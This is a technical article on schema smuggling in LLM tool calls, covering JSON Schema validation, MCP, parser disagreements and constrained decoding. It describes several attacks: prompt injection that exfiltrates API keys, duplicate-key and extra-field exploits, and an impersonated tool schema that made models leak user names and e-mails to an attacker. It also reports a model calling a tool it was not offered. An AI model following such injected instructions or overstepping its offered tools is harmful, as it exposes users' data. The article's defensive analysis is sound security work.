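# Signature detection, LLM validators and schema enforcement for structured LLM tool calls

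## Tool calls, schemas and the meaning of schema smuggling

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. To let a model look up an order, send an e-mail or pay out money, developers connect it to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that the model can request by name. This request, known as a tool call, is a short piece of structured data that names the tool and gives its arguments. Software outside the model reads the call, decides whether to allow it and, if so, runs it. An agent is a model that works through a task by making one tool call after another.

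Schema smuggling uses the structure of a structured tool call to get harmful content past the checks on that call. Developers have three main candidate defences. Pattern signatures search a call for strings known to be bad. An LLM-based validator is a second model that reads and judges the call. Schema enforcement requires the call to match a machine-readable description of its fields and types, either by checking the call after the model writes it or by restricting what the model can write. These defences examine different things, so their effectiveness depends a good deal on where in the call the harmful content sits.

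Tool calls already make up a large share of business use of models. For *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, which hosts and routes models, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 32.7% of requests involved tool calls, and about 21.2% asked for output in a fixed structure, with little overlap between the two groups. These figures come from one company at one moment, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

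### A refund call in JSON

Take an online shop whose customer-service agent has a tool named `refund_order`, with three arguments: `order_id`, `amount` and `reason`. A customer, Ana, writes that her lamp came with a cracked shade and asks for $20 back on her own order, ord-1001. If all goes well, the model writes these arguments:

```json
{"order_id": "ord-1001", "amount": 20, "reason": "Lamp's shade arrived cracked; wants $20 back"}
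```

The notation is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format for structured data that programs in most languages can read. A JSON object is a set of name/value pairs in curly brackets, and a value can be a string, a number, true, false, null, an array or another object. Text is well-formed if it follows the grammar in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017). TC39, the committee that maintains JavaScript, has a parallel standard, *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, with the same test for a conforming text.

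JSON's rules for well-formed text are loose. A string can hold almost any characters, including program code or more JSON, and a writer can replace most characters with a numeric escape. Names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards is a recommendation, not a requirement. Bray warns that software behaves unpredictably when it receives a repeated name. Many programs keep only the last copy, others reject the object, and some return every copy. In October 2025 a reader reported the recommendation as an error, arguing that TC39's standard places no such restriction on names. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records that an editor rejected the report a day later. An object with a repeated name is therefore still well-formed JSON, but its meaning depends on the parser, the program that turns the text into data. Bray also allows parsers to accept forms that are not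 JSON.

JSON Schema is a language for describing what a piece of JSON should look like, and its descriptions are usually JSON too. The IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines schemas as documents that "describe and constrain JSON values". The refund tool's schema could be this one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
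    "amount": {"type": "number"},
    "reason": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"]
}
```

A call that matches the schema is schema-valid. The shop's schema above requires three fields and fixes their types, but it allows a fourth because JSON Schema permits undeclared fields by default. In a test case from the Go programming language's source repository, the schema declares `foo` and `bar`, and an object with an additional `quux` still passes. To forbid undeclared fields, the developer has to set `additionalProperties` to false, which makes the schema closed, but the shop's schema doesn't do this, so it is open.

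The shop may not have written `refund_order` itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to tools that other people write and host. The application that contains the model runs a client, which exchanges messages with a server that offers tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of tools and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each. To use a tool, it sends back the name and the arguments. The official Model Context Protocol blog (2026) described the revision of 28 July 2026 as the largest since launch. Among other changes, tool authors may now use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026). The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and control access,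 and recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. The Model Context Protocol overview acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles by itself, so these duties fall on the people who build the software.

### The path of a call and who can change it

The arguments pass through several programs, often from different makers, between the model and the refund. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz trace this route in detail in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, a November 2026 preprint. Ana's call would follow it roughly like this.

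The model bases a tool call on all the material it is given: the shop's instructions, Ana's message, the tool descriptions, and whatever earlier tools have returned, such as an order record or the text of an attachment. Anyone who wrote part of that material can influence the call. They usually do so through prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction even though the writer has no authority to give one. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a case in which a document led an AI system to find API keys (the passwords that programs use) in a Google Drive account and put them into the web address of an image. Loading the image then sent the keys to an outside server. Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The writer's influence on the call is still indirect,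 because the model may reword the text, shorten it or refuse to follow it.

The provider, meaning the company or local server that runs the model, turns the generated text into a tool-call object. Some providers parse the arguments first, while others pass them on as a JSON string for the next program to parse. Aalto University's programming course *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* shows students a call with its arguments in such a string, then lists the work left for the application: parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether the call should run. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz leave out the case of a dishonest provider, which could change anything. This is reasonable, since an application that cannot trust its provider has more serious problems than schemas.

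Next, the call often passes through a gateway. Companies use gateways to switch between providers, whose formats differ, so a gateway parses the call and writes it out again in another format. Whoever controls a gateway, router or proxy on the route can rewrite the call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cite an earlier measurement of 428 API routers that found several that openly alter calls. An open rewrite is easier to stop, because a later guard receives the altered call and can reject it. It is harder to stop an intermediary that writes bytes the guard will read one way and the executor another. The new MCP revision also lets a tool's author have selected arguments copied into the headers of the web request, so that a gateway can route on them without parsing the body. The value then travels in two places, and a decision that the gateway bases on the header holds for the server only if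 the two copies match.

The shop's own software receives the call through an SDK (a library of ready-made code) and an agent framework, which parse the arguments again, look up the tool by name and often check the arguments against its schema. A dishonest publisher can affect the outcome without touching the call at this point, because it wrote the tool's schema. It can leave the schema open, set default values that only some components apply, or add a field for the model to fill in. *Les Dissonances* (2025), a study of agents that use many third-party tools, describes the wider danger that malicious tools can tamper with an agent's task or collect the user's data. A familiar tool name is weak protection, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) says only that names should be unique within one server. Two servers can each offer a `refund_order`, and the protocol warns developers not to rely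 on the server's own name to tell them apart.

The guard decides whether the call may run and usually logs its decision. It can be a permission check in the framework, a policy in a gateway, a filter that looks for confidential data, or a person who approves or rejects the call. The person also relies on a parser, because the approval window shows the call after some component has parsed it.

The final component is the executor, such as an MCP server. It decodes the arguments into its own data structure and runs the tool, often by inserting the values into a command, file path or database query. It may also pass them to another program. The tool result then goes back to the model as input, and a hostile tool server can misuse that channel too.

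Some of these positions take an attacker much more effort to reach than others. Writing an e-mail or a web page that an agent will read takes almost none. Publishing a tool takes some work, and a developer must then install it. Getting onto the route between provider and executor is probably hardest, but an attacker who manages it can write any bytes without having to manipulate the model. A defence that works against the author of an e-mail may therefore fail against a compromised gateway, so a test result means little unless the tester states which attacker it assumes.

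### What people mean by schema smuggling

The term "schema smuggling" is recent. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cite a 2025 post by a practitioner, Aviral Srivastava, titled "Schema Smuggling: Breaking AI Tool-Calls with Parser Quirks". According to them, Srivastava lists oddities in how parsers read tool calls and assumes that a model writes whatever an attacker puts in its input. Their own tests only partly support that assumption.

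They give the parser problem a different name, tool-call smuggling, after HTTP request smuggling, an older attack on websites in which two servers parse the boundary between requests differently. In the tool-call version, the guard and the executor parse the same bytes as two different calls. The guard approves one call, the executor runs the other, and the log records the approved one. This can happen even if neither program has a bug and nobody has fooled the model.

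Zenity Labs' *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents* uses a third name for an overlapping group of attacks, which exploit language models' tendency to fill in the rest of a half-completed structure. It distinguishes three variants. In schema exploitation, the model completes extra fields inside a legitimate tool's schema. In argument exploitation, a parameter's value contains a command. In workflow exploitation, an attacker's markup takes over the whole sequence of steps. None of these requires two parsers to disagree, so DSI overlaps with tool-call smuggling less than the similar names suggest. The post describes demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but gives no success rates, so it is more useful for classifying the attacks than for judging how often they work.

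Von Hippel and Miyazono approach the subject through language-theoretic security, which treats many security holes as parsing failures. They see the danger in parsers that gain features one by one, without isolation from the rest of the application, until an attacker can control them with crafted input. They propose formally specifying what a call may contain and checking the generated text against that specification. They don't use any of the three newer names.

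"Schema smuggling" has no settled meaning, so anyone who meets the term elsewhere should check how the writer is using it. The narrow meaning, parser disagreement, suits a programmer who wants to remove one class of fault. A wider meaning works better for comparing defences. In this sense, schema smuggling is getting content past a check by using the structure of a call or result that conforms, or seems to conform, to its schema. This includes parser disagreement, extra fields that an open schema lets through, and text fields that carry code or further JSON. A shop has to deal with all of them at once, and a product that stops one may do nothing about the others.

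### Four properties of a call

Developers can mean several things when they call a tool call "valid". A call is well-formed if a JSON parser can read it, and schema-valid if it also matches a given schema. Schema validity therefore depends on which schema is used. A call with a fourth field passes the shop's open schema but fails a closed one, and the guard and the executor may hold different versions of the same schema.

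A call is read alike if every component on the route resolves it to the same tool name and arguments. Let *b* be the bytes of the call, *g(b)* the call as the guard parses it, and *x(b)* the call as the executor parses it. The guard checks *g(b)*, but the executor issues the refund according to *x(b)*, so the guard's verdict applies to the refund only if *g(b) = x(b)*. Whether they are equal depends on both the bytes and the programs, so the same bytes can be harmless in one shop and dangerous in another, and testing either parser alone does not reveal the problem.

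A call is authorised if the user the agent acts for has a right to the action and has asked for it. In the same notation, *x(b)* must belong to *P(u, t)*, the set of actions that user *u* has a right to and a standing request for at time *t*. Ana has a right to refunds on her own orders, and she asked for a $20 refund on one of them.

A call can have all of the first three properties and still be unauthorised. Suppose a call requests a $20 refund on ord-2002, which belongs to another customer, Ben. The call is well-formed, it matches the schema, and every component parses it the same way. It is authorised if Ben is in the conversation and has asked for the refund, but not if Ana is, even though the bytes are identical. A check that uses only the bytes, the schema and the parsers cannot distinguish these cases. The guard also needs facts from outside the call: who is asking, what they asked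 for, and whose order it is.

The Model Context Protocol applies the same principle in its advice on handles, the identifiers a server issues for things like a shopping basket. A handle is "a name, not a capability", so a server that knows its callers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. If a server cannot identify its callers, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the protocol advises making handles unguessable and short-lived.

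The unauthorised part of a tool call can be the tool's name. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), a post from the AI lab Answer.AI, demonstrates this with Anthropic's Sonnet model. The model received the description of a single GitHub tool, for listing issues, but the code that ran its calls could access all of the client's functions. The model called `get_me`, which it had not been offered, and obtained the user's e-mail address. The call worked because the function existed and the code did not check the requested name against the list of tools on offer. The developers have since added this check to their libraries.

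A schema can carry permissions. The shop could generate a new schema for each conversation and list Ana's own orders as the only permitted values of `order_id`, which would catch the request for Ben's order. MCP has a related option, since a server may show different tools to callers with different permissions. But the shop's authorisation comes from first looking up which orders are Ana's. The schema only records the result, and it becomes out of date when the facts change.

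### Six test calls and a control

Six variants of Ana's call, labelled A to F, fail in different places. Each is harmless as it stands. The control is the call the model should have written.

```text
Control  {"order_id": "ord-1001", "amount": 20,
          "reason": "Lamp's shade arrived cracked; wants $20 back"}

A        {"order_id": "ord-1001", "amount": "20", "reason": "Cracked shade"}

B        {"order_id": "ord-1001", "amount": 20, "reason": "Cracked shade",
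          "email": "ana@example.com"}

C        {"order_id": "ord-1001", "order_id": "ord-2002", "amount": 20,
          "reason": "Cracked shade"}

D        {"order_id": "ord-1001", "amount": 20,
          "reason": "Cracked shade $(date)"}

E        {"order_id": "ord-2002", "amount": 20, "reason": "Cracked shade"}

F        {"order_id": "ord-1001", "amount": 20,
          "reason": "{\"note\": \"Cracked shade\", \"amount\": 200}"}
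```

| Call | Well-formed | Schema-valid | Read alike | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A: amount of the wrong type | yes | **no** | only if no component converts the text | yes |
| B: undeclared e-mail field | yes | open schema: yes; closed: **no** | only if all components treat the field alike | refund yes; sharing the address **no** |
| C: `order_id` twice | yes | yes, with either copy | **no** | Ana's order yes; Ben's **no** |
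| D: code fragment in `reason` | yes | yes | yes, as JSON | refund yes; running the code **no** |
| E: another customer's order | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| F: JSON text in `reason` | yes | yes | **no**, once a later program parses it | $20 yes; $200 **no** |

Call A gives the amount as text where the schema requires a number. Its basic fault is that it doesn't match the schema, but the error is mild because Ana did ask for twenty dollars. MCP lets the server report this kind of error in the tool result so that the model can correct the call and try again. However, some components silently convert the text to a number, as one official MCP SDK did in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests, while others reject it. If a guard and an executor differ on this point, they are no longer processing the same call.

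Call B adds a field with Ana's e-mail address, which makes the call invalid only if the schema is closed. If an outside payment company runs the refund tool, the call sends the address outside the shop, which a request for a refund did not cover. In the conference talk *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) warn that the arguments alone can reveal personal information, before any result comes back. Their example is an agent on a home device that looks up the weather at the user's doctor's office and so sends the coordinates to a third party. The weather tool needs the location, so a closed schema would let it through. Closing the schema blocks the undeclared field in B but does not address what the declared fields contain.

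Extra fields also appear when nobody is attacking. *Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes invented fields when they called the edit tool of Pi, a coding agent. The edits were usually correct, and Ronacher did not see the problem with older Claude models. Pi rejected the calls and asked the model to try again. A guard that treats every undeclared field as an attack would raise a fair number of false alarms, but these would do little harm if the guard only refused the call and asked for a new one.

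Call C contains the same key twice, with a different order each time. It is well-formed because Bray's standard only recommends unique names, and a validator accepts it whichever copy it keeps because both values are strings. The problem arises when two components keep different copies. A guard that keeps the first approves a refund on Ana's order, and an executor that keeps the last refunds Ben's. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that real components often interpret repeated or disguised keys differently.

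Call D has the code fragment `$(date)` in its free-text `reason` field. A Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands, replaces this fragment with the current date. Every JSON parser returns the same string for it, and Ana did ask for the refund. The call is dangerous only if the executor pastes `reason` into a command line, where the shell would run code that nobody approved. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe a similar problem with databases, in which a tool runs whatever query the model writes instead of restricting it to a safe subset of the query language. The danger therefore depends on code that runs after the guard, which the guard often cannot inspect.

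Call E requests Ben's order during a conversation with Ana. It violates only authorisation. Arguably this is not smuggling, since the wrong order number is plainly visible in the field meant for it. E belongs in the set because a vendor can truthfully advertise that every tool call matches its schema and still let this one through every time.

Call F puts JSON text inside `reason`, which the guard reads as a string. A later program, perhaps a bookkeeping script that expects structured notes, parses the string and finds an amount of 200. If the script acts on that figure, the shop pays out ten times what Ana asked for and the guard approved. In a survey of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found 24, on six servers, that take JSON text in a string argument. The publishers mention this in prose, but none marks it in the schema, so a guard that works from the schema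 alone will treat the argument as ordinary text.

The control is there because a guard could stop the other six calls by refusing every call. The control's `reason` contains an apostrophe, a semicolon and a dollar sign, which are ordinary in a complaint about a lamp but also common in program code. A guard that blocks the control has produced a false positive.

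## Checking a call against a schema

The simplest use of a schema is to check a call after the model has written it. A validator, a program that compares JSON with a schema, first parses the text. If the text isn't well-formed, the check ends there. Otherwise the validator tests the resulting object against every keyword in the schema and lists the failures. The surrounding software must then reject the failed call, repair it, or return the error to the model for another try. Providers can also apply a schema while the model is still writing, through constrained decoding, but checking afterwards works with any model and also covers calls that a gateway has altered.

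Validation is fast, gives the same answer every time and involves no second model that an attacker could manipulate. However, it checks only the constraints that the schema's author wrote down, and authors leave many out.

### Tightening the refund schema

An empty schema accepts every JSON value, and each keyword the developer adds rules something out. API Design Matters' *Master JSON Schema's Subtleties* quotes the core specification's rule that a missing keyword must never make a value fail. A schema with `properties` but no `type` therefore accepts a bare string in place of the whole object, because `properties` applies only to objects. Likewise, `minimum` applies only to numbers, so if the developer gave `amount` a minimum but no type, the text `"20"` in call A would pass. Ajv, a popular validator, rejects a schema that has `properties` without the matching type, but JSON Schema doesn't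 require other validators to do so.

The shop's first schema already states the types and the required fields. A tighter version could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^ord-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 100},
    "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
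  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The table shows each restriction separately. The last two are enumerations, which are lists of permitted values set with the `enum` keyword. The shop could add them to the schema above.

| Restriction | Calls it stops |
|---|---|
| Types | A, unless the validator converts text to numbers |
| Required fields | none |
| `amount` above 0 and at most 100 | none |
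| `order_id` in the shop's format | none |
| `reason` of at most 200 characters | none |
| No undeclared fields | B |
| `order_id` only from a list of Ana's orders | E, and C if the validator keeps the last copy |
| `reason` only from a list of stock reasons, "Cracked shade" among them | D and F, but also the control |

Four of these restrictions stop none of the six calls but are still worth having. Without `required`, an empty object would pass. The cap on `amount` limits what the shop can lose through any single call, even if someone has manipulated the model. The pattern keeps file paths and commands out of `order_id`, but only if it includes `^` and `$` to tie it to the start and end of the text. The *object* page of the official JSON Schema guide warns that without them, a pattern for field names can match anywhere within the name. Patterns for values behave the same way.

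Calls D and F are hard to block with a schema because `reason` is free text. A pattern that bans apostrophes, semicolons and dollar signs would stop D, but it would also stop the control. The length limit doesn't help either, because the JSON text in F is 40 characters long and the legitimate complaint in the control is 44. Banning curly brackets would stop F and would block few legitimate calls, since few customers type them. The developer could also ban the particular fragment in D, but that would be an attack signature inside a schema, and it would work about as well there as anywhere else.

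An enumeration of stock reasons solves the problem because it leaves nowhere to put code or JSON. The control fails as written, although a model given the list would presumably pick "Cracked shade". The shop loses the customer's own description, which may or may not matter.

### Why undeclared fields get through

The rule about missing keywords also explains why JSON Schema is open by default. If a schema omits `additionalProperties`, the validator treats it as an empty schema, which accepts anything. This lets an older program keep reading messages from a newer one that has added fields. dottxt's *additional properties*, documentation from a company that makes structured-output software, also recommends an open container for things like vendor-specific keys. Tool calls have less need for openness because the developer knows exactly which arguments the function takes. The same documentation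 ranks closing the schema among the most valuable settings in production. Otherwise, the model may add a helpful-looking `notes` or `timestamp` field that passes validation and causes a bug later.

Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` closes a single object to undeclared fields, so any object nested inside it stays open until the developer closes that one too. The setting also allows only the fields declared alongside it. If a developer closes a base schema and then extends it with `allOf`, which combines schemas, the validator rejects the extension's own fields as undeclared. A later JSON Schema keyword, `unevaluatedProperties`, takes account of fields declared across the combined schemas, but a developer who doesn't know about it may well fix the error by deleting the restriction.

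The Model Context Protocol's tools specification recommends a closed schema for tools that take no parameters, but its sample tools with parameters, such as a weather lookup, all have open schemas.

Tool publishers have followed the sample. The survey by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz took its 5,778 tools from the 100 most-used servers in Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers, and from six official reference servers. Every schema accepts undeclared fields at the top level, so a guard that checks calls against the published schemas will let those fields through. The survey doesn't show what each server does with an extra field, because the researchers read the schemas as the registry serves them and ran no server code. The handlers in the official MCP SDKs, for instance, drop it.

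### When validators disagree

Two components can use the same schema and still treat a call differently. The most common cause in the survey is the `default` keyword, which gives a value for an optional field. Some components insert that value when the field is missing, and others leave the field out. Suppose `refund_order` had an optional `method` field with the default "card", and the shop's policy required approval for card refunds. A guard that doesn't fill in defaults would find no method and allow the call. The executor would then fill in "card" and issue the refund without the required approval.

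Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz checked the 4,693 distinct schemas in their collection with two validators under two versions of JSON Schema. They also took a call that omitted the fields with defaults and compared its arguments with and without the defaults filled in. Across 64 servers, 558 schemas (11.9%) led to different arguments or verdicts. Only 17 of these involved a disagreement about whether the schema itself was valid, and the other 541 were about defaults. The total therefore mostly reflects how many publishers declare defaults (60.4% of the servers have at least one) rather than how unreliable validators are.

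Ordinary traffic triggers this difference. When the researchers gave six commercial models a tool with an optional field, five of them left the field out in all 40 of their calls. This is usually harmless, but it becomes a security problem when the guard's decision depends on the missing value, as in the card example. The survey doesn't measure how often that happens.

Schema versions cause the rarer disagreements. In the 2019 edition and earlier ones, such as draft-07, the keyword `items` could take a list of schemas, one per position in an array. The 2020-12 edition dropped that form. In a test with such a schema, validators for draft-07 accepted the schema and rejected the arguments, while validators for 2020-12 rejected the schema itself. Both refused the call, but the software around them may handle invalid arguments and an invalid schema very differently. Validators usually have to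 choose a version themselves, since 99.8% of the tools name none. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) now sets a rule that a schema without a version counts as 2020-12, and that a component must return an error if it encounters a version it doesn't support.

The same document also covers attacks that use schemas. A schema can refer to another schema at a network address, so whoever controls that address could change the rules after the shop has approved them. Components must not fetch such references automatically, and they should reject a schema with an unresolved reference instead of treating the missing part as if it allowed anything. They should also limit a schema's depth and the time spent on it, because a hostile publisher can nest enough conditions to stall the validator.

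### Whose copy of the schema

The guard and the executor may hold different schemas, even without an attack. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's list of tools now comes with a time limit within which clients may reuse their stored copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If the shop's supplier updates `refund_order` during that time, a guard using its stored copy checks calls against the old fields.

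It can also happen by design. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built a server that impersonates a well-known file-reading tool, using the tool's usual name and its official schema with one extra required field. The agent also read a shared note explaining what to put in that field. The guard used the tool's name to look up its own copy of the official schema, which allows unlisted fields. It checked the file path, ignored the extra field and logged only the path.

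The researchers tested this attack on gpt-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. The name of the user's workstation, which appeared only in the user's request, reached the attacker's server in 29 of 30 trials. That request favored the attacker by telling the model to follow the note's requirements exactly, but with neutral requests the name still reached the server in 23 of 30 trials. When the researchers removed the note, the models filled the field in 24 of 25 trials but never with the name. The schema was therefore enough to get the field filled, and the note led the models to put the name in it.

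A second version used ten tools from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The user's e-mail address leaked through the added field on all ten tools, in 133 of 150 attempts. Anthropic's classifier, a filter outside the model, blocked the other 17, which were all requests to Opus.

After the researchers closed the guard's copy of the schema, it denied all 74 file-reader calls and all 133 τ-bench calls that included the field.

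This result was expected, since a closed schema rejects every undeclared field. It depends on the guard having a copy of the schema that was approved before the attack. If the guard had fetched the schema from the attacker's server, the extra field would have been declared, and closing the schema would have changed nothing. A developer who wants this protection has to store the approved schema, close it, and accept that a legitimate update with a new field will fail until somebody reviews it. The rates measure how readily models fill in a field. The researchers designed the guard's lookup by name themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many deployed guards have this gap.

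### Reject, repair or retry

Strict schema checks can cause calls to fail even when nobody is attacking, as happened when newer Claude models invented fields for Pi's edit tool. Ronacher traced the invented fields to a nested list of edits, in which each entry should hold only the old text and the new text. The models added a plausible third field, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and the name varied between attempts. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. A fresh one-line request never reproduced the fault, so the 20% figure applies to a bad session and is not a general failure rate. Anthropic's strict mode ended the failures in his runs.

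Ronacher hypothesizes that the newer models learned the habit in an environment that tolerated malformed calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, silently drops unknown fields, accepts alternative names for some parameters and converts types. If Anthropic trained the models in something similar, a malformed call would still have finished the task and earned its reward. Older Claude models and the OpenAI Codex models he tested don't show the fault, which fits this explanation, but outsiders can't inspect the training to confirm it.

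Silent repair is attractive because the user never notices the fault. For call A, turning `"20"` into 20 is harmless, and for call B, dropping the e-mail field leaves exactly the refund that Ana asked for. But for call C, a program that picks one of the two order numbers is guessing whose money to pay out.

Even a harmless repair works only if the executor receives the repaired call. If the guard drops a field from its own copy but the original call is forwarded, the executor still receives the field. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz read the source code of gateways that pass on every field when they translate a call between providers' formats. In their experiment, when the executor received the repaired call without the added field, no user data leaked, so repair worked as well as rejection. The attacker's server then refused the calls because its own schema required the field, so the attack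 failed visibly.

Zenity Labs advises developers to reject any field that the validated schema doesn't list. That seems the better default for a tool that moves money, because an unexpected field can be the only sign of a swapped schema, and silently repairing the call would remove that sign. For a text editor that one user runs on their own files, dropping the field and logging it is probably good enough.

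Rejecting a call also does less harm if the model can correct it and try again. To allow this, the Model Context Protocol proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors* stopped classifying a failed validation as a protocol error.

*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) includes a small demonstration with a fictitious bank, where transfers above $10,000 need an approval code. One version of the tool states this rule only in the field's description. The other uses `if` and `then` in the schema to make the code a required field for large amounts. Caldeira sent both versions a transfer of $12,500 without the code. The first returned only "transfer rejected", so the agent couldn't tell what to fix. The second named the missing field, and the agent copied the code from the user's prompt, retried once and succeeded.

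The demonstration is one scripted case with no failure rates, and Caldeira withheld the approval code on the first attempt because a capable model would often include it. Its rules for retrying are still sensible. The agent has a limited number of attempts, may not resend identical arguments, and may not make up a value to satisfy the schema. The last rule is difficult because a schema can require an approval code but can't establish that anyone gave approval, and in the demonstration the correct code is printed in the schema itself. Caldeira says that a real bank would verify the approval on its server. Retrying can also help an attacker, since a model that follows injected instructions will presumably fix a malformed harmful call as readily as a harmless one.

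Few publishers write schemas of this kind so far. In the survey by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2.0% of tools use `anyOf`, `oneOf`, `allOf` or `$ref`, the keywords that combine or reuse parts of a schema.

### From schema-valid to safe

Vendors and developers sometimes reason that a call which matches its schema is safe to run. For that to follow, three things have to be true:

1. The executor runs the same call that the validator checked.
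2. Any value that fits its field is harmless wherever the executor puts it.
3. Any action that the schema can express is one that this user may take.

Call C is a counterexample to the claim that the executor runs the same call the validator checked, because the two can keep different copies of a repeated key. Fixing this requires controlling how many times the call is parsed and by what. Stricter validation doesn't solve the problem.

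Call D is the counterexample to the claim about harmless values, because its code fragment fits the field and is dangerous only in a shell. A developer could tighten the pattern on `reason` to reject such fragments, but would then have to know every way a later program might use the text. It is easier to fix the executor so that the refund tool passes `reason` to the other program as a separate argument, without a shell. D is then harmless, and the schema doesn't need to change.

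Call E is a counterexample to the claim about permitted actions, because Ben's order number has the right type and format. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, tells developers to check ownership themselves, against the caller's identity, on every call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should authorise each action separately instead of granting broad trust at the start.

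The reasoning holds for some tools. MCP's sample clock takes no parameters and has a closed schema, so a valid call has no room for smuggled content. A tool whose arguments are all short lists and bounded numbers comes close, as long as every user may use every value. `refund_order` fails on two counts, because it accepts free text and its arguments identify things that belong to particular people. The same is probably true of most useful business tools.

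### Checking a query with its own grammar

Free text is hardest to defend when the text is a program. MCP's specification includes a sample tool, `execute_sql`, that takes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The schema describes the query as a string, so it allows any query, from a harmless lookup to one that deletes a table.

HeimdaLLM, an open-source library, checks the string's contents by parsing it as SQL. According to HeimdaLLM's *SQL*, its grammar is deliberately incomplete. It defines `SELECT`, which reads data, but omits the statements that change or delete data, so the parser rejects them without a list of forbidden commands. It allows tables to be combined only through inner joins that match on equal values, because outer joins can return rows that belong to other users.

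A second component, the constraint validator, then examines the parsed query. The developer lists the permitted columns and functions and can require a condition that ties the results to the person asking. HeimdaLLM walks through the tree of conditions and accepts the required one only if `AND` connects it at every level, because a query could otherwise include the condition but make it optional by joining it to an alternative with `OR`. It also checks the columns that a query uses for filtering or sorting, since someone who may not read a secret column could otherwise work out its contents letter by letter from which rows come back.

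HeimdaLLM's required condition partly addresses the problem in call E. If the shop's agent looked up orders by writing SQL, a query without a condition on Ana's customer number would fail validation, whatever the customer or an injected document had asked for. The application still has to supply the identity, but the library can confirm that a free-form query respects it, which a JSON schema can't do.

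HeimdaLLM's *SQL Reconstruction* describes repairing a query before the final check. The first pass removes forbidden columns from the output and adds or lowers the row limit. The repaired query then goes through full validation, so a mistaken repair can't bypass the check. A query with a forbidden column in a filter still fails.

The documentation describes the limits of this approach. A permitted query can still set off a trigger, a routine stored in the database that runs automatically and may change data. A permitted function can have side effects, and any fault in the grammar weakens the defence. HeimdaLLM's *Construct trusted SQL queries from untrusted input* advises against production use without a careful risk assessment until an independent security audit is complete, and the project reports no miss rate or false positive rate. The method also needs a separate grammar for each language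 that an argument can contain. Writing one is a reasonable amount of work for SQL but would be much harder for shell commands, and it isn't possible for free text such as Ana's complaint about her lamp.

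## Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes a tool call, whereas a validator can reject a bad call only after it is written. At each step, software removes every token that would break the schema, and the model generates one of the tokens that remain. Developers who host their own models can add an engine for this, such as XGrammar, Outlines or Guidance (whose constraint engine is a separate library, llguidance). Customers of the large providers can turn on a setting, which for tool calls is usually called strict mode.

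Constrained decoding saves retries and makes some malformed calls impossible. It also pushes the model towards a call that fits the schema when the model would otherwise write something else, such as a refusal.

### From schema to mask

A language model generates text in tokens, which are pieces ranging from a single character to a whole word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

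Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, write out the constrained version of this loop as a short algorithm. For the refund tool it runs roughly like this:

1. The engine compiles the schema into a grammar or an automaton, which is a map of all the texts that the schema allows.
2. It follows the text written so far and finds its position on that map. After `"amount": `, for example, a number has to come next.
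3. It works out which tokens could continue the text from that position. A digit could, but a quotation mark or a letter could not. The resulting list of permitted and forbidden tokens is the mask.
4. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the engine sets those of the forbidden tokens to zero.
5. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, draws a token and returns to step 2. The loop ends when it draws the token that marks the end of the text, which the mask permits only once the object is complete.

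A single token can contain the end of one value and the start of the next field, so the engine has to test whole tokens against the grammar. A vocabulary can have more than a hundred thousand tokens. Engines do this work at different times. Outlines converts the schema into regular expressions before generation starts, which took 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema in tests by Geng and colleagues. Guidance and llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, work out most of the constraints during generation. XGrammar also compiles before generation, while the model is processing the prompt.

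Steps 4 and 5 amount to one formula. If *p(t)* is the probability that the model gives to token *t*, the constrained probability is

```text
p'(t) = p(t) · 1[t allowed] / (sum of p over allowed tokens)
```

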